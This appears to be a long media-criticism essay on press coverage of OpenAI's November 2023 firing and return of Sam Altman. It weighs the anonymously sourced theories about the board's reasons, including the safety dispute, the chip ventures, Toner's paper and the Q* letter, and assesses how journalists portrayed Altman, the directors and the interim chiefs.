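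Lichtenberg and Ivanova also gave the best reasons to doubt the comparison with Steve Jobs's departure from Apple. Jobs fell out with John Sculley, the chief executive he had recruited, after sales of the Lisa and the Macintosh disappointed, and Apple's board sided with Sculley. Accounts differ on whether Jobs quit or was fired. By contrast, OpenAI's product was selling well, and no rival executive had asked the board to take sides. Unlike most founders, Altman owned no shares. Most importantly, OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission, not to shareholders. Lichtenberg and Ivanova suggested that the people who fired Altman may have been something like idealistic charity trustees. According to their headline, the leading theory "tells a different story" from the one about Jobs.

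Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made the objection more sharply on X the next day. In a post quoted by Stuff, a South African technology site, he wrote that most coverage treated the event as "a corporate board firing a high-performing CEO at the peak of their success", and so misunderstood the directors' legal duties. Ord was not a neutral observer, because he is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement to which Toner and McCauley had ties. But he was right about the Jobs comparison, which only works if OpenAI's board resembled Apple's.

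Ord's complaint is too strong as a description of the first reports, though. Axios explained the nonprofit and the cap on investors' returns in its first story. The BBC text on RNZ noted that the directors held no shares and that their responsibility was to the mission, and SiliconANGLE suggested that the sentence about OpenAI's charter might help explain the firing. Reporters had the legal facts from the start but usually put them well below the news of the surprise firing.

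### A season of *Succession*

By the weekend, writers were also comparing the story to *Succession*, the HBO series about a family fighting over who will run its media company. The series had ended that May. Oreskovic wrote that the story had "more twists and plot changes" than a season of the show, with a cast to match. On Monday The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, described "an epic backstabbing scene" worthy of the show.

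The *Succession* comparison is less flattering to Altman than the Jobs one, because it presents him as one schemer among many rather than a wronged genius. It also turns each development into a plot twist, which shifts attention from why the board acted to who will win. It described the pace of events better than "coup" did, since OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday and Tuesday and then went back to the first.

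The speed of the coverage led to errors. The Conversation's article misidentified Brockman as chief technology officer, which was Murati's job. A Daily Beast opinion piece misidentified Altman as chairman, which was Brockman's position, and called Microsoft's late-night offer a "dramatic resolution", although it did not resolve the dispute. The piece did try to go beyond the television comparison, calling the affair "more than just Succession: AI Edition" and criticizing OpenAI for pushing society-changing technology on the public while failing to manage itself properly. That criticism didn't depend on which side deserved to win, though the same sentence called the firing "a boardroom coup".

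The comparison was still being made at the end, on Wednesday 22 November, when The Ringer (2023), a sports and culture site, likened the five days to "a whole season of Succession". Its writer admitted having listened on the Friday to a "highly speculative and information-light" audio discussion on X, co-hosted by Martin Shkreli, the former drug company executive convicted of fraud. *OpenAI's Dysfunctional Thanksgiving*, an account of the week by the business technology site InformationWeek, had "Coup Drama" in its headline and listed five key players. It called Nadella "The Head of the Table", although Microsoft had no seat on the board.

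## Anonymously sourced reports on why the board acted

Almost no one knew why the directors had fired Altman. Reporters started looking for the reason on Friday afternoon, and by the following Wednesday night they had published at least seven explanations, nearly all from unnamed sources.

### Friday night: safety against speed

The Information, a subscription technology news site, ran its first item at 1 p.m. on Friday, half an hour after the board statement, under the headline "OpenAI Ousts Sam Altman for Misleading Board". At 7:13 p.m. it ran another, "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman", and reported that the divisions "could explain" his abrupt departure. The directors had complained that Altman misled them, but had not complained of a split over safety.

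The longer article on the split, by Jon Victor and three colleagues, relied on "people with knowledge of the situation" and the transcript of that afternoon's staff meeting. Its opening sentence said the firing "followed" arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The word means only that the arguments came first, though many readers will take it to mean that they caused the firing. The article gave little evidence that these arguments influenced the board. It reported, as a guess by some employees, that the coup question at that meeting "implied" Sutskever "may have felt" Altman was moving too quickly to sell the software.

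Kara Swisher told much the same story on X that night. In posts relayed by Slashdot, her sources described a dispute between a profit-seeking side under Altman, which was moving at a speed that "could be seen as too risky", and a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. They said Altman had pushed "too far, too fast" at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where he presented consumer-style products. One source was "on the Sam side" and called the firing a coup, while another thought it was the right move. If both described the dispute in the same way, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two of Altman's friends would be.

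Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported Sutskever's remarks to staff from a single source, "a person briefed on his remarks", who may not have been in the room. In the passage that Gruber (2023) quoted, Sutskever dismissed the phrase "hostile takeover" and said the firing was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. The transcript confirms the report despite its weak sourcing.

It is easy to read too much into his answer, because a director would say he was protecting the mission whether he wanted to slow the company down or thought the chief executive was deceiving the people responsible for that mission.

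Some early reports gave Sutskever reasons other than AI safety. Insiders told Ars Technica that the firing was mostly a "power play", the result of a clash between Sutskever and Altman over Altman's management style and appetite for publicity. Cade Metz of the Times, in an article that the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald republished, cited three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking. They said he worried that the technology could be dangerous and that Altman was not paying enough attention to the risk. Two of them added that he objected to his diminished role in the company. In the next sentence, Metz summed up the conflict as one "between fast growth and AI safety" and left out the diminished role.

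### Chips and Gulf money

By Saturday Bloomberg was reporting disagreements over safety, the speed of development and commercialisation, as described by one person familiar with the matter. Its story, republished by The Japan Times (2023), added that Altman's ambitions "may have also played a role". According to a person with knowledge of the proposal, he had been trying to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a company that would make AI chips to compete with Nvidia. He was also courting Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SoftBank, for a company that would make AI devices with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

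Bloomberg's fuller account on Sunday, which ran in Fortune as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), gave the chip project's code name, Tigris. It also named two Gulf funds and reported that Microsoft was interested in backing the project. The venture did not exist yet, and the talks were at an early stage. OpenAI, SoftBank and one of the funds declined to comment, and the other fund did not immediately respond.

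The reporting on the fundraising was detailed, and no one seems to have denied it during the five days. Reports linking it to the firing were much weaker. On Sunday Bloomberg wrote, without attribution, that the side ventures had "added complexity to an already strained relationship with the board". A chief executive who raises money for his own chip company, which might then sell to his employer, has an obvious conflict of interest and ought to tell the directors about it. Bloomberg did not report whether Altman had told them, the one fact that could have tied the chip venture to the board's complaint about candour.

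The Wall Street Journal's sources went further and named the two ventures as one of the board's concerns, according to *Who Is the OpenAI Board* (Cao, 2023), an Observer article from the Tuesday. The idea still faded, and by the end of the month the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) mentioned the chip company only as a sign of how much computing power OpenAI needed.

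### Two denials with names attached

The Information reported on Lightcap's memo at 10:58 a.m. on Saturday, less than sixteen hours after the first report of a safety split. The memo ruled out "malfeasance" and attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed it in full, and The Washington Post also obtained it, so there was no need to doubt that it was genuine.

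Lightcap's full message to staff is less decisive than the widely quoted sentence from it. He began by writing that the announcement "took us all by surprise". Managers had held several conversations with the board "to try to better understand the reasons", he wrote, and were still talking to it. In the next paragraph he wrote that "we can say definitively" what the reasons were not. Both statements can be true, since the directors could have told him what to rule out without telling him much else. But he was passing on claims from people who were not explaining themselves, and he had worried staff and customers to reassure.

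His wording also ruled out less than it seemed to. In his list of practices that had played no part in the firing, "safety" most naturally refers to a lapse by the company, such as skipping a test. Directors who thought Altman was selling products too fast could have fired him without finding any such lapse.

Shear's denial was stronger, and nobody produced better evidence against the safety explanation during the five days. He had just spoken to the directors and was writing under his own name. In a postscript to the X post introducing himself as interim chief executive, published at 1:01 a.m. on Monday, Shear (2023) wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning" before taking the job. He said the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wasn't crazy enough to take the job without the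 board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models, which counts directly against the theory that the directors wanted to stop selling them.

Readers who doubted Shear pointed to the word "specific", which left room for a general disagreement. He also did not hint at the real reason, and one person replied, "What was it then? Asking for humanity." Bloomberg later reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Shear had been unable to get written documentation of the board's detailed reasoning. This doesn't mean he was given no reason, but his denial of the safety story, like Lightcap's earlier one, relied on what the directors had told him.

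### Old rifts and small grievances

The fullest version of the safety explanation appeared at about the same time as Shear's denial, in "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", an Atlantic article by Charlie Warzel and Karen Hao, who was researching a book on OpenAI. They traced the weekend's events back to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, which they wrote had sent OpenAI "in polar-opposite directions" and worsened existing rifts. Altman had referred to "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. In their account, Altman and Brockman pushed for more products while Sutskever worried about the mission, and safety researchers were unhappy at how quickly the company had released GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

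Willison called this outstanding reporting and thought it "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from a disagreement about speed and caution. Hao and Warzel did show that the disagreement was real and had divided staff since 2019, but a rift that old doesn't explain why four directors acted on a particular Friday in November 2023.

Employees had meanwhile heard much less serious reasons. According to Business Insider, the two explanations they received were that Altman had given two people the same project and that he had told two directors different things about an employee. The story's headline, as listed in the pseudonymous writer Gwern's online bibliography of reporting on Altman, described staff that Monday as "Unconvinced and Furious".

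These reasons may have made less of an impression than talk of danger to humanity because they sound very minor as grounds for firing the head of a company worth perhaps $86 billion. But telling two directors different things is an example of not being candid with the board, and none of the safety reports had included such an example.

### Altman's quarrel with Toner

On Tuesday, hours before the agreement on Altman's return, The New York Times published *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), which editors updated once he was back. The newspaper had a document to support its account of a confrontation, a few weeks before the firing, over a research paper that Toner had co-written for her centre at Georgetown. The paper dealt with how outsiders can judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. It praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former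 OpenAI researchers, for delaying its chatbot Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

Altman told colleagues in an email seen by the Times that he had reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Senior leaders including Sutskever then discussed whether to remove her from the board, according to a person involved in the conversations. Sutskever soon sided with her against Altman.

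The same article also gave a more mundane explanation. Three directors had left the board earlier in the year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. They had vetted four candidates for one seat without choosing any, according to two people familiar with the deliberations, and the stalemate deepened the division between the other four directors and Altman and Brockman. With the board so small, a change of one seat could have decided who controlled it.

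Willison wrote that this was the first reporting he had seen to offer "a glimmer of an explanation". It was more concrete than any earlier report. The email is strong evidence that Altman was angry with Toner, and it gives Toner a reason to distrust him. It doesn't explain why D'Angelo or McCauley voted to fire him, and it makes Sutskever's vote more puzzling, because he had been among those discussing Toner's removal. The Times article comes closest to the board's stated reason when it reports that Sutskever thought Altman "was not always being honest" with the directors, but it gives no example.

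### The Q* letter

On Wednesday 22 November, after Altman had won his job back, Reuters reported another possible reason for his firing in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). Two people familiar with the matter said that several researchers had written to the board, warning that a discovery could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which had solved maths problems at the level of a schoolchild. Some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI, because a maths problem has one right answer and a system that reliably finds it may be able to reason.

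Reuters acknowledged that it had not seen the letter, had received no response from the researchers who wrote it, and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances.

According to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), Reuters initially reported that Murati had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had only told staff what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. Reuters added this reply, and later versions of the story do not use the word "precipitated". The headline now places the letter "ahead of" the firing, although a copy on the site of The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, still has "precipitated" in its web address. Capital Brief, an Australian business news site, wrote that the letter "prompted the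 board to oust Altman", just after noting that Reuters hadn't seen the letter.

People close to the board, also speaking anonymously, immediately disputed the story. One told The Verge that the directors never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. A few days later, Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer reported the same in *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. On 30 November, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who said it wasn't clear that anyone had written a letter.

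The denials are more convincing than the original claim on whether the letter reached the board. A researcher may know that colleagues drafted a letter without knowing whether a director received it, while people close to the board are more likely to know. Those people had some reason to play the letter down if it made the board look panicky, but The Messenger's sources were not the only ones to deny the claim. Q* itself seems to have been real, since The Information reported separately that it had worried some staff, who thought the company lacked proper safeguards for commercialising such advanced models.

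Talk of a breakthrough also predated the Reuters story. The day before the firing, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that in the past couple of weeks he had been in the room for a new discovery, and by Saturday Ars Technica was reporting rumours of a breakthrough. Reuters repeated his remark near the end of its story and followed it with a one-sentence paragraph: "A day later, the board fired Altman."

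A different letter circulated that week, unsigned and supposedly from OpenAI staff, accusing Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation". It appeared briefly on GitHub, and Elon Musk posted a link to it. Platformer reported that the board had never received this letter either.

### What the directors left unsaid

Over the five days, the directors gave the public one sentence about Altman's candour and told staff very little more. On Sunday they wrote to employees that their decision was "not about any singular incident" and that Altman had "lost the trust of the board of directors", according to Cao. Managers pressed them for an explanation throughout the weekend but got little in reply. Wiggers (2023) reported in TechCrunch that the directors cited possible legal challenges as their reason for keeping quiet.

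The board's only public explanation, that Altman was "not consistently candid", was vague enough to fit almost any claim about him. He might have hidden the chip talks, misled directors while trying to remove Toner, or kept quiet about Q*. No director would deny any of these theories to a reporter on the record. Even people willing to give their names were guessing. Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, published an essay asking whether he had got Altman fired.

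Reporters generally made too little use of the Sunday message. If the directors were telling the truth, no single quarrel, letter or business deal was the reason for the firing, and reporters who named one were probably mistaking an example for the cause. Reuters' phrase about a longer list of grievances was consistent with the message, but its headline was not.

Toner gave the first real explanation from a director on 29 November, when she resigned. She wrote on X that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In December, after most people had settled on a version of the story, she told The Wall Street Journal that the goal had been to strengthen OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

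### Why the safety storyline lasted

Coverage usually presented the dispute as one between safety and profit. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* divided the industry into "doomers", who fear AI, and "boomers", who want it quickly. On 30 November the Columbia Journalism Review acknowledged that reporters had several competing theories, but concluded that those in favour of accelerating AI research "appear to have won the day". It called Toner and Sutskever two of the strongest advocates of caution. It also described Toner's paper as a study of the potential risks of AI research, which makes the paper sound more alarmist than it was.

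Part of the reason is timing. The safety story came out on Friday evening, before any denial, in a year when writing about AI had come to discuss danger much more. It also fit OpenAI's structure. Once reporters had explained that a charity controlled the company, readers could easily suppose that the charity had finally objected to the company.

The denials gave reporters nothing to replace the safety story. Lightcap cited a "breakdown in communication", and Shear said the reason was "completely different" from safety but didn't name it. An editor who abandoned the safety story on Monday would have had to write that nobody knew why the directors had acted, which was accurate but hard to sustain over several days of coverage.

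Toner's words helped it persist. On a call with the directors hours after the firing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said they were endangering the company. Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent" with the mission, according to the Times, which cited three people on the call. In Wiggers' article that Wednesday, this had become a claim that triggering OpenAI's collapse "would actually be consistent" with the mission. Her point was correct as a statement about a charity's duties, but repeated without the context, it made her sound like someone who had set out to wreck the company for the sake of humanity.

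Reporters still had good reason to keep safety in the story. Several outlets had heard about the disagreement, and Swisher's sources included people on both sides of the firing. The one director who spoke to staff had justified the firing by citing the company's mission. The two denials were narrowly worded, and neither came from someone who had been on the board. Most importantly, a dispute at OpenAI could be about both safety and honesty. The directors were responsible for the mission and depended on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. If he was in a hurry and told them less than they needed to know, reporters could have described that one complaint as being about safety or about honesty.

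Newton made a related argument in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published on the day of the staff revolt. He wrote that OpenAI's worth would never matter to most people, but that what it built and how it deployed it would. The board's job was to manage the tension between the two, and he thought it had "botched its role badly". On this view, the public had good reason to read about safety whether or not it was why the board fired Altman.

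That is a good reason to write about the rift but a poor one to call it the cause. Bloomberg's Sunday story struck about the right balance by printing the anonymous claim about safety and Lightcap's denial in consecutive paragraphs and letting readers compare them. Writers who still presented the firing as an attempt to slow down AI after Monday knew more about the two camps than they had on Friday, but they had hardly any more evidence that the vote was about the camps' disagreement.

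### What unnamed sources can establish

Anonymous sources are good at establishing that something happened. The Times had seen Altman's email, The Information had a transcript, and three people on the call told the Times what Kwon and Toner said to each other. Because these reports relied on documents or witnesses, readers lose little by not knowing the sources' names.

Anonymously sourced reports are much worse at establishing motive, especially the shared motive of four people. "Familiar with his thinking" may mean that Sutskever confided in someone, or that a colleague drew conclusions from his mood. "Familiar with the matter" is even vaguer. Having several sources helps less than it seems to, because readers can't tell whether two people learned something independently or heard it from the same third person. Readers also can't tell whether The Information, Bloomberg and the Times had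 separate sources or were all talking to the same few people.

Readers also can't weigh an unnamed person's interests. Reuters said its source on Q* was not authorised to speak for the company, which suggests the source was an insider but doesn't show which side they were on. By then, nearly everyone at OpenAI had taken a side, and most had a financial stake in the tender offer.

Three unnamed people told the Times that the scientist who went on to found Anthropic had tried with others in 2021 to get the board to push Altman out. Anthropic denied this on the record, saying there had been "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman". The three people may have been right, and a company has good reason to deny such a thing, but readers had no way to find out.

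| Reason | First reported (Pacific time) | Source | Response by the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against speed and profit | Fri 17 Nov, 7:13 p.m. | The Information: people with knowledge, and a meeting transcript | Lightcap, Shear and Toner each denied a version of it |
| Sutskever's reduced role | Weekend of 18 Nov | The Times, in Deccan Herald: two people | No known denial, but later accounts rarely used it |
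| Chip and device ventures | By Sat 18 Nov | Bloomberg, in The Japan Times: one person | No known denial of the fundraising |
| Breakdown in communication | Sat 18 Nov, 10:58 a.m. | Lightcap's memo, in Axios | Nobody gave details |
| Two small grievances about staff and projects | Mon 20 Nov | Business Insider, listed by Gwern | Employees found them unconvincing |
| Toner's paper and the empty board seats | Tue 21 Nov | The New York Times: an email, and unnamed people | Toner defended the paper |
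| The Q* letter | Wed 22 Nov | Tong and colleagues: two people | Unnamed people told three outlets that the board never received it |

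## Portraits of Altman, the directors and the interim chiefs

From Saturday 18 November, outlets ran profiles of the main figures, many with headlines that began "Who is" or "Meet". Reporters could look up who the directors were, though nobody outside the board could say for certain why they had voted as they did. Hardly any of the writers seem to have interviewed their subjects that week. They worked from old magazine articles, podcasts and posts on X, so their portrayal of each person depended partly on what that person had already said in public.

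A profile's wording is good evidence of that role, since readers who see the word "mastermind" learn whom to blame. It is weaker evidence of slant, because flattering words can be accurate and a striking phrase may not be typical of the coverage. A few newsrooms' phrases also appeared in many outlets. The Oman Observer, for example, ran a Reuters portrait of Altman and a New York Times portrait of Murati. A fairer test of slant is whether writers described the same conduct or belief the same way in people on both sides.

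### Altman, the face of AI

eNCA's *Sam Altman, ousted pioneer of OpenAI, is serial entrepreneur*, a profile by the news agency AFP on a South African site, introduces him as "the tech titan behind ChatGPT". It quotes two people besides Altman, and both admired him. One, whose start-up had Y Combinator's backing, found him "intense, but in a good way", and the other, an analyst, thought him "a very deep thinker".

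A Reuters portrait that Saturday, published by Oman Observer as *In ousting Sam Altman, ChatGPT loses its best fundraiser* (2023), was more ambivalent. It called Altman a "Silicon Valley superstar" and "plucky to the end", but also said he had presented himself as "the benevolent wizard behind the curtain", a figure who is a fraud in *The Wizard of Oz*. On Sunday a profile in The Japan Times (2023) called him "the most Silicon Valley person alive" and followed this with a one-line paragraph saying that he was fired.

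Several outlets also called him the "face" of AI or of the AI boom. That was true, but it made Altman and the company hard to tell apart, which made his firing look like an attack by the board on OpenAI itself. Hagy (2023), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, a Fortune profile from the Tuesday, wrote that OpenAI "seemed to cut off its own head". A photo caption in the Australian newspaper The Nightly, which republished Goswami and Capoot's CNBC article *Sam Altman’s back*, even called him the "inventor" of ChatGPT. The AP story in Fortune had called him a "wunderkind" but noted that he had not trained as an AI engineer, and Lichtenberg and Ivanova attributed his fame to raising money and betting on ambitious technology.

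Hagy's profile is the clearest portrait of a wronged founder from the five days. Hagy calls Altman "the deposed founder" and a "visionary" who "appeared unfazed". The headline quotes Y Combinator's Paul Graham, who wrote in 2008 that you could parachute Altman onto an island of cannibals and find him king five years later. The article is time-stamped about eight hours before OpenAI announced Altman's return, and Hagy writes that where he would go next was "anybody's guess". The headline also mentions a "dramatic return", which editors either added later or used to mean his move to Microsoft.

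TIME's *2023 CEO of the Year* (2023), written after Altman was formally back, portrayed him as a returning victor, "a superstar founder with immaculate vibes" and "Silicon Valley royalty". This portrait was more restrained than the heroic one Stanusch and Rogers found on LinkedIn, and the magazine also wrote that the episode left "lingering questions" about Altman and the company.

### Doubts about Altman

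Less admiring portraits of Altman were harder to find during the five days. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, written after Microsoft's offer, called him a "nerd-celebrity CEO" and "AI's most effective salesman". It asked whether he had lied to his board and said the hint of deception "seems significant". It also described his weekend attempt to regain his job as a "countercoup", though few people used the language of coups for his side.

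The newsletter Newcomer had better evidence. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that some directors "genuinely felt Altman was dishonest and unreliable" with them, and believed they couldn't oversee the company because they couldn't believe what he said. Tsai had added this passage to his round-up by Monday. It was closer to the board statement than the better-known stories about safety or Q* were. Newcomer's writer also asked what had worried the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and remarked that anyone following the news would think Altman's return was already settled.

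Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman "was always nice to me" but had "lied to me on various occasions" and had treated others worse. This is one person's account, but few people on either side described their own experience under their own names that week. Tsai's round-up included it by 22 November.

Tsai's next update, on 27 November, quoted a Washington Post report about Graham that came out after Altman had won his job back. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that in 2019 Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to remove Altman from Y Combinator, worried that Altman put his own interests ahead of the organisation's. Profile writers had relied on Graham more than anyone else to vouch for Altman's character. AP quoted his tribute from 2014. Hagy quoted him from 2008 and 2009, and wrote that Altman had left Y Combinator "amid a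 staff shakeup". If the Post's sources were right, those tributes were badly out of date.

### Sutskever, from plotter to penitent

The first portraits of Sutskever were respectful. In *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, published by Fortune on the Saturday, Mollman (2023) called him "a man at the center of it all" and asked in the headline why he was so worried about superintelligence (AI that outmatches humans) "going rogue". Mollman drew on Sutskever's interview with MIT Technology Review the month before and on recent comments by Elon Musk, who had called him a "good human" with a "good heart". But Mollman also suggested, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, that Sutskever's worries explained the firing.

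By Monday, descriptions of Sutskever were harsher. Hinchliffe and Abrams (2023), writing about Mira Murati in Fortune's newsletter on powerful women, said he had "spearheaded" the move. Another article in Fortune (2023) that day called him the presumed "board ringleader, exploiting a strategic disagreement" over how fast to sell AI. "Exploiting" implies that he used the disagreement as a pretext, and no published evidence supported that. The word was a particularly poor choice because the article was about Sutskever's apology.

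Early on November 20, Ilya Sutskever posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do all he could "to reunite the company". He regretted the damage, but he did not withdraw the accusation that Altman had been less than candid or say that the directors had been wrong to distrust him. "The board's actions" was also an odd phrase for him to use, since he was the director who had told Altman he was fired.

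The night before, all four directors had signed a memo telling staff that the board "firmly stands by its decision". *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the report by The New York Times, which saw the memo. So within a day, Sutskever went from defending the firing to regretting it and signing the staff letter.

Journalists presented Sutskever's reversal as repentance. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman’s Shock Firing* said he had "changed his tune". On Tuesday, *Meet the OpenAI exec who told Sam Altman he was fired* (Singh, 2023), in the Indian magazine Business Today, said he had at first looked like "the mastermind in this OpenAI board coup", until "a plot twist". Goswami and Capoot described an "about-face" and cited a report that a plea from Brockman's wife had helped to change his mind. Sutskever had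 officiated at the couple's wedding. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* noted that Altman reposted Sutskever's apology with three red hearts.

Sutskever's change of heart should have weakened the idea that he had been the ringleader. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out for most of another two days after he sided with Altman, which suggests that they had their own reasons. Few writers drew that conclusion. Well after Altman's return, Futurism's *Diversity Fire* still described "the eccentric Sutskever" as reportedly spearheading a coup.

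### Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, the strangers

Most people who followed the affair had never heard of two of the directors. John Loeber, who pieced together the board's history from archived web pages and OpenAI's nonprofit filings, wrote on the Saturday that everyone on "Tech Twitter" had been asking "who on earth are Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner?" He explained that hardly anybody had paid attention to changes to the board because they had never been the biggest news about OpenAI. AP had described each outside director only by job title.

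The Washington Post's coverage that day was better. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, wrote that the directors other than Sutskever were "more closely aligned with a movement to stop existential risks" than with building a business. This description was odd, because the same article attributed the power struggle to Sutskever's fears about safety, and D'Angelo was running a technology company. As evidence about D'Angelo, the reporters cited his remark to Forbes in January that he could see "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology firms. He didn't reply to their questions.

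D'Angelo's role kept changing. Rumour made him a rival with a grudge, since Quora was developing a chatbot platform called Poe. His only visible response, reported by Fox Business, was to repost another chief executive's message that the idea he had gone crazy or was being "vindictive over some feature overlap" seemed wrong. The fullest portrait of the directors is Today in the Markets' *Who were the OpenAI board members that sacked Sam Altman*, a newspaper article from 22 November that a finance site reposted. The article called D'Angelo "the only survivor of the corporate crisis". It quoted a former colleague at Quora who thought him a poor communicator, and the former head of Reddit, who called him "ridiculously rational". It also reported that Altman had praised him in 2017 as one of Silicon Valley's smartest chief executives.

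The article opened by calling all four directors "kingmakers" who had "plunged the start-up into crisis", but its portraits of the two women, Toner and McCauley, were more sympathetic. Jeffrey Ding, an AI researcher who had written a paper with Toner, said she had "really good judgment" and could speak to both sides of arguments about AI. McCauley was "low-profile", and an unnamed person who had worked closely with her found it "very hard to picture her acting rashly or recklessly". Toby Ord, who served with both women on a research group's advisory board, called them "highly intelligent, thoughtful and morally serious". Other people who knew the directors pointed to their limited corporate experience and to how badly they had handled Friday's announcement.

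In the New Statesman on 22 November, *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests* (Dunn, 2023) called the directors "boardroom clerics" and said the board's structure gave them a power they could never really use. Dunn sympathised with their purpose and quoted Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who knew some of them, explaining that their charter was to develop AI "in a beneficial way" and not to make money. But the comparison with Thomas Becket and Thomas More also makes them seem unworldly, as if anyone else would have seen the outcome coming. The Nation, by contrast, used religious language for everyone and counted Altman among the "seers".

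Goswami and Capoot contrasted an old board that "included academics and researchers" with new directors who had "extensive backgrounds in business and technology". This overstates the change. McCauley, an old director, had run GeoSim Systems, a company that makes 3D models of cities, and D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, sat on both boards. Futurism noted that the new board had no women. In CNBC's list of six old and new directors, only McCauley's entry named a spouse, an actor.

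### The effective-altruism label

Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have concluded that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. De Vynck and colleagues described Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement without naming it. They wrote that both worked for think tanks "backed by Open Philanthropy", a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, and that Toner had spoken at conferences for "a philanthropic movement closely tied to AI safety". Today in the Markets called both women supporters of effective altruism. Dunn reported that McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, an organisation within the movement, and wrote of the new board, "Gone are the scientists and effective altruists". Fox Business listed Toner's former job at Open Philanthropy but didn't mention the movement.

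The Post explained that Open Philanthropy had put $30 million into OpenAI to gain a board seat and steer the company towards safety. Toner held the seat that had belonged to the foundation's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, whose wife had co-founded Anthropic. Reporters were right to mention these connections, which might have affected how Toner understood her job.

The label is much weaker as an explanation of the vote. No outlet reported comparable ties for Sutskever or D'Angelo, who cast half of the votes against Altman. The label also suggested that the two women had acted out of fear of AI, although the directors had complained about Altman's candour and Shear had denied that a specific safety disagreement was the reason.

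The label also made a common belief look peculiar to the directors. Hagy reported that Altman had helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared AI's power, and that he had stocked up on guns, gold and gas masks for the end of the world. AFP put his survival supplies under the subheading "Fast cars and survival". Both articles presented his fears as a colourful hobby. Hinchliffe and Abrams attributed to "AI extremists" the worry that superintelligence could overtake humanity. A few paragraphs later they quoted Murati, whom they presented as an optimist, saying there was a small chance that AI would mean "the end of civilization" and that this was well worth thinking about. A defender of the label could answer that Altman and Murati feared AI and built products anyway, while people expected the directors to act on their fears. But nobody had established that this expectation was correct.

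### Murati and Shear

The portraits of Murati were the warmest and the quickest to go out of date. On Saturday, Fortune published *Mira Murati is suddenly in charge at OpenAI as interim CEO* (Mollman, 2023). A New York Times profile, republished on Sunday by the Oman Observer as *Meet Mira Murati, the engineer now leading OpenAI* (2023), described her as having worked "behind the scenes" for years and now "stepping into the limelight". Current and former employees told the Times that she had in effect been running the company's operations. Nadella had also vouched for her in a tribute he wrote for Time before Altman was fired.

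These portraits presented Murati as a capable deputy who had earned promotion. They quoted her only from earlier interviews, so readers did not learn what she thought of the firing. By Sunday, while profiles were introducing her as Altman's successor, she was urging the board to reinstate him, according to the Bloomberg report that Oreskovic summarised. On Monday morning Hinchliffe and Abrams described her as only "briefly at the center" of the story, but the photo caption below still said she was leading OpenAI.

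Writers profiling Shear drew heavily on his years of unguarded posts. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) explained his importance first by his public support for a "slowdown" in AI, then by his estimate that the risk to humanity's existence was between 5 and 50 per cent. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI’s new ‘super opinionated’ CEO Emmett Shear*, a Bloomberg profile, warned that his "apparent lack of filter" could cause problems. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* linked him to the "AI doomer" community through a passing mention near the end of a 660,000-word novel. The detail is entertaining but gives readers almost no idea of how he would run a company.

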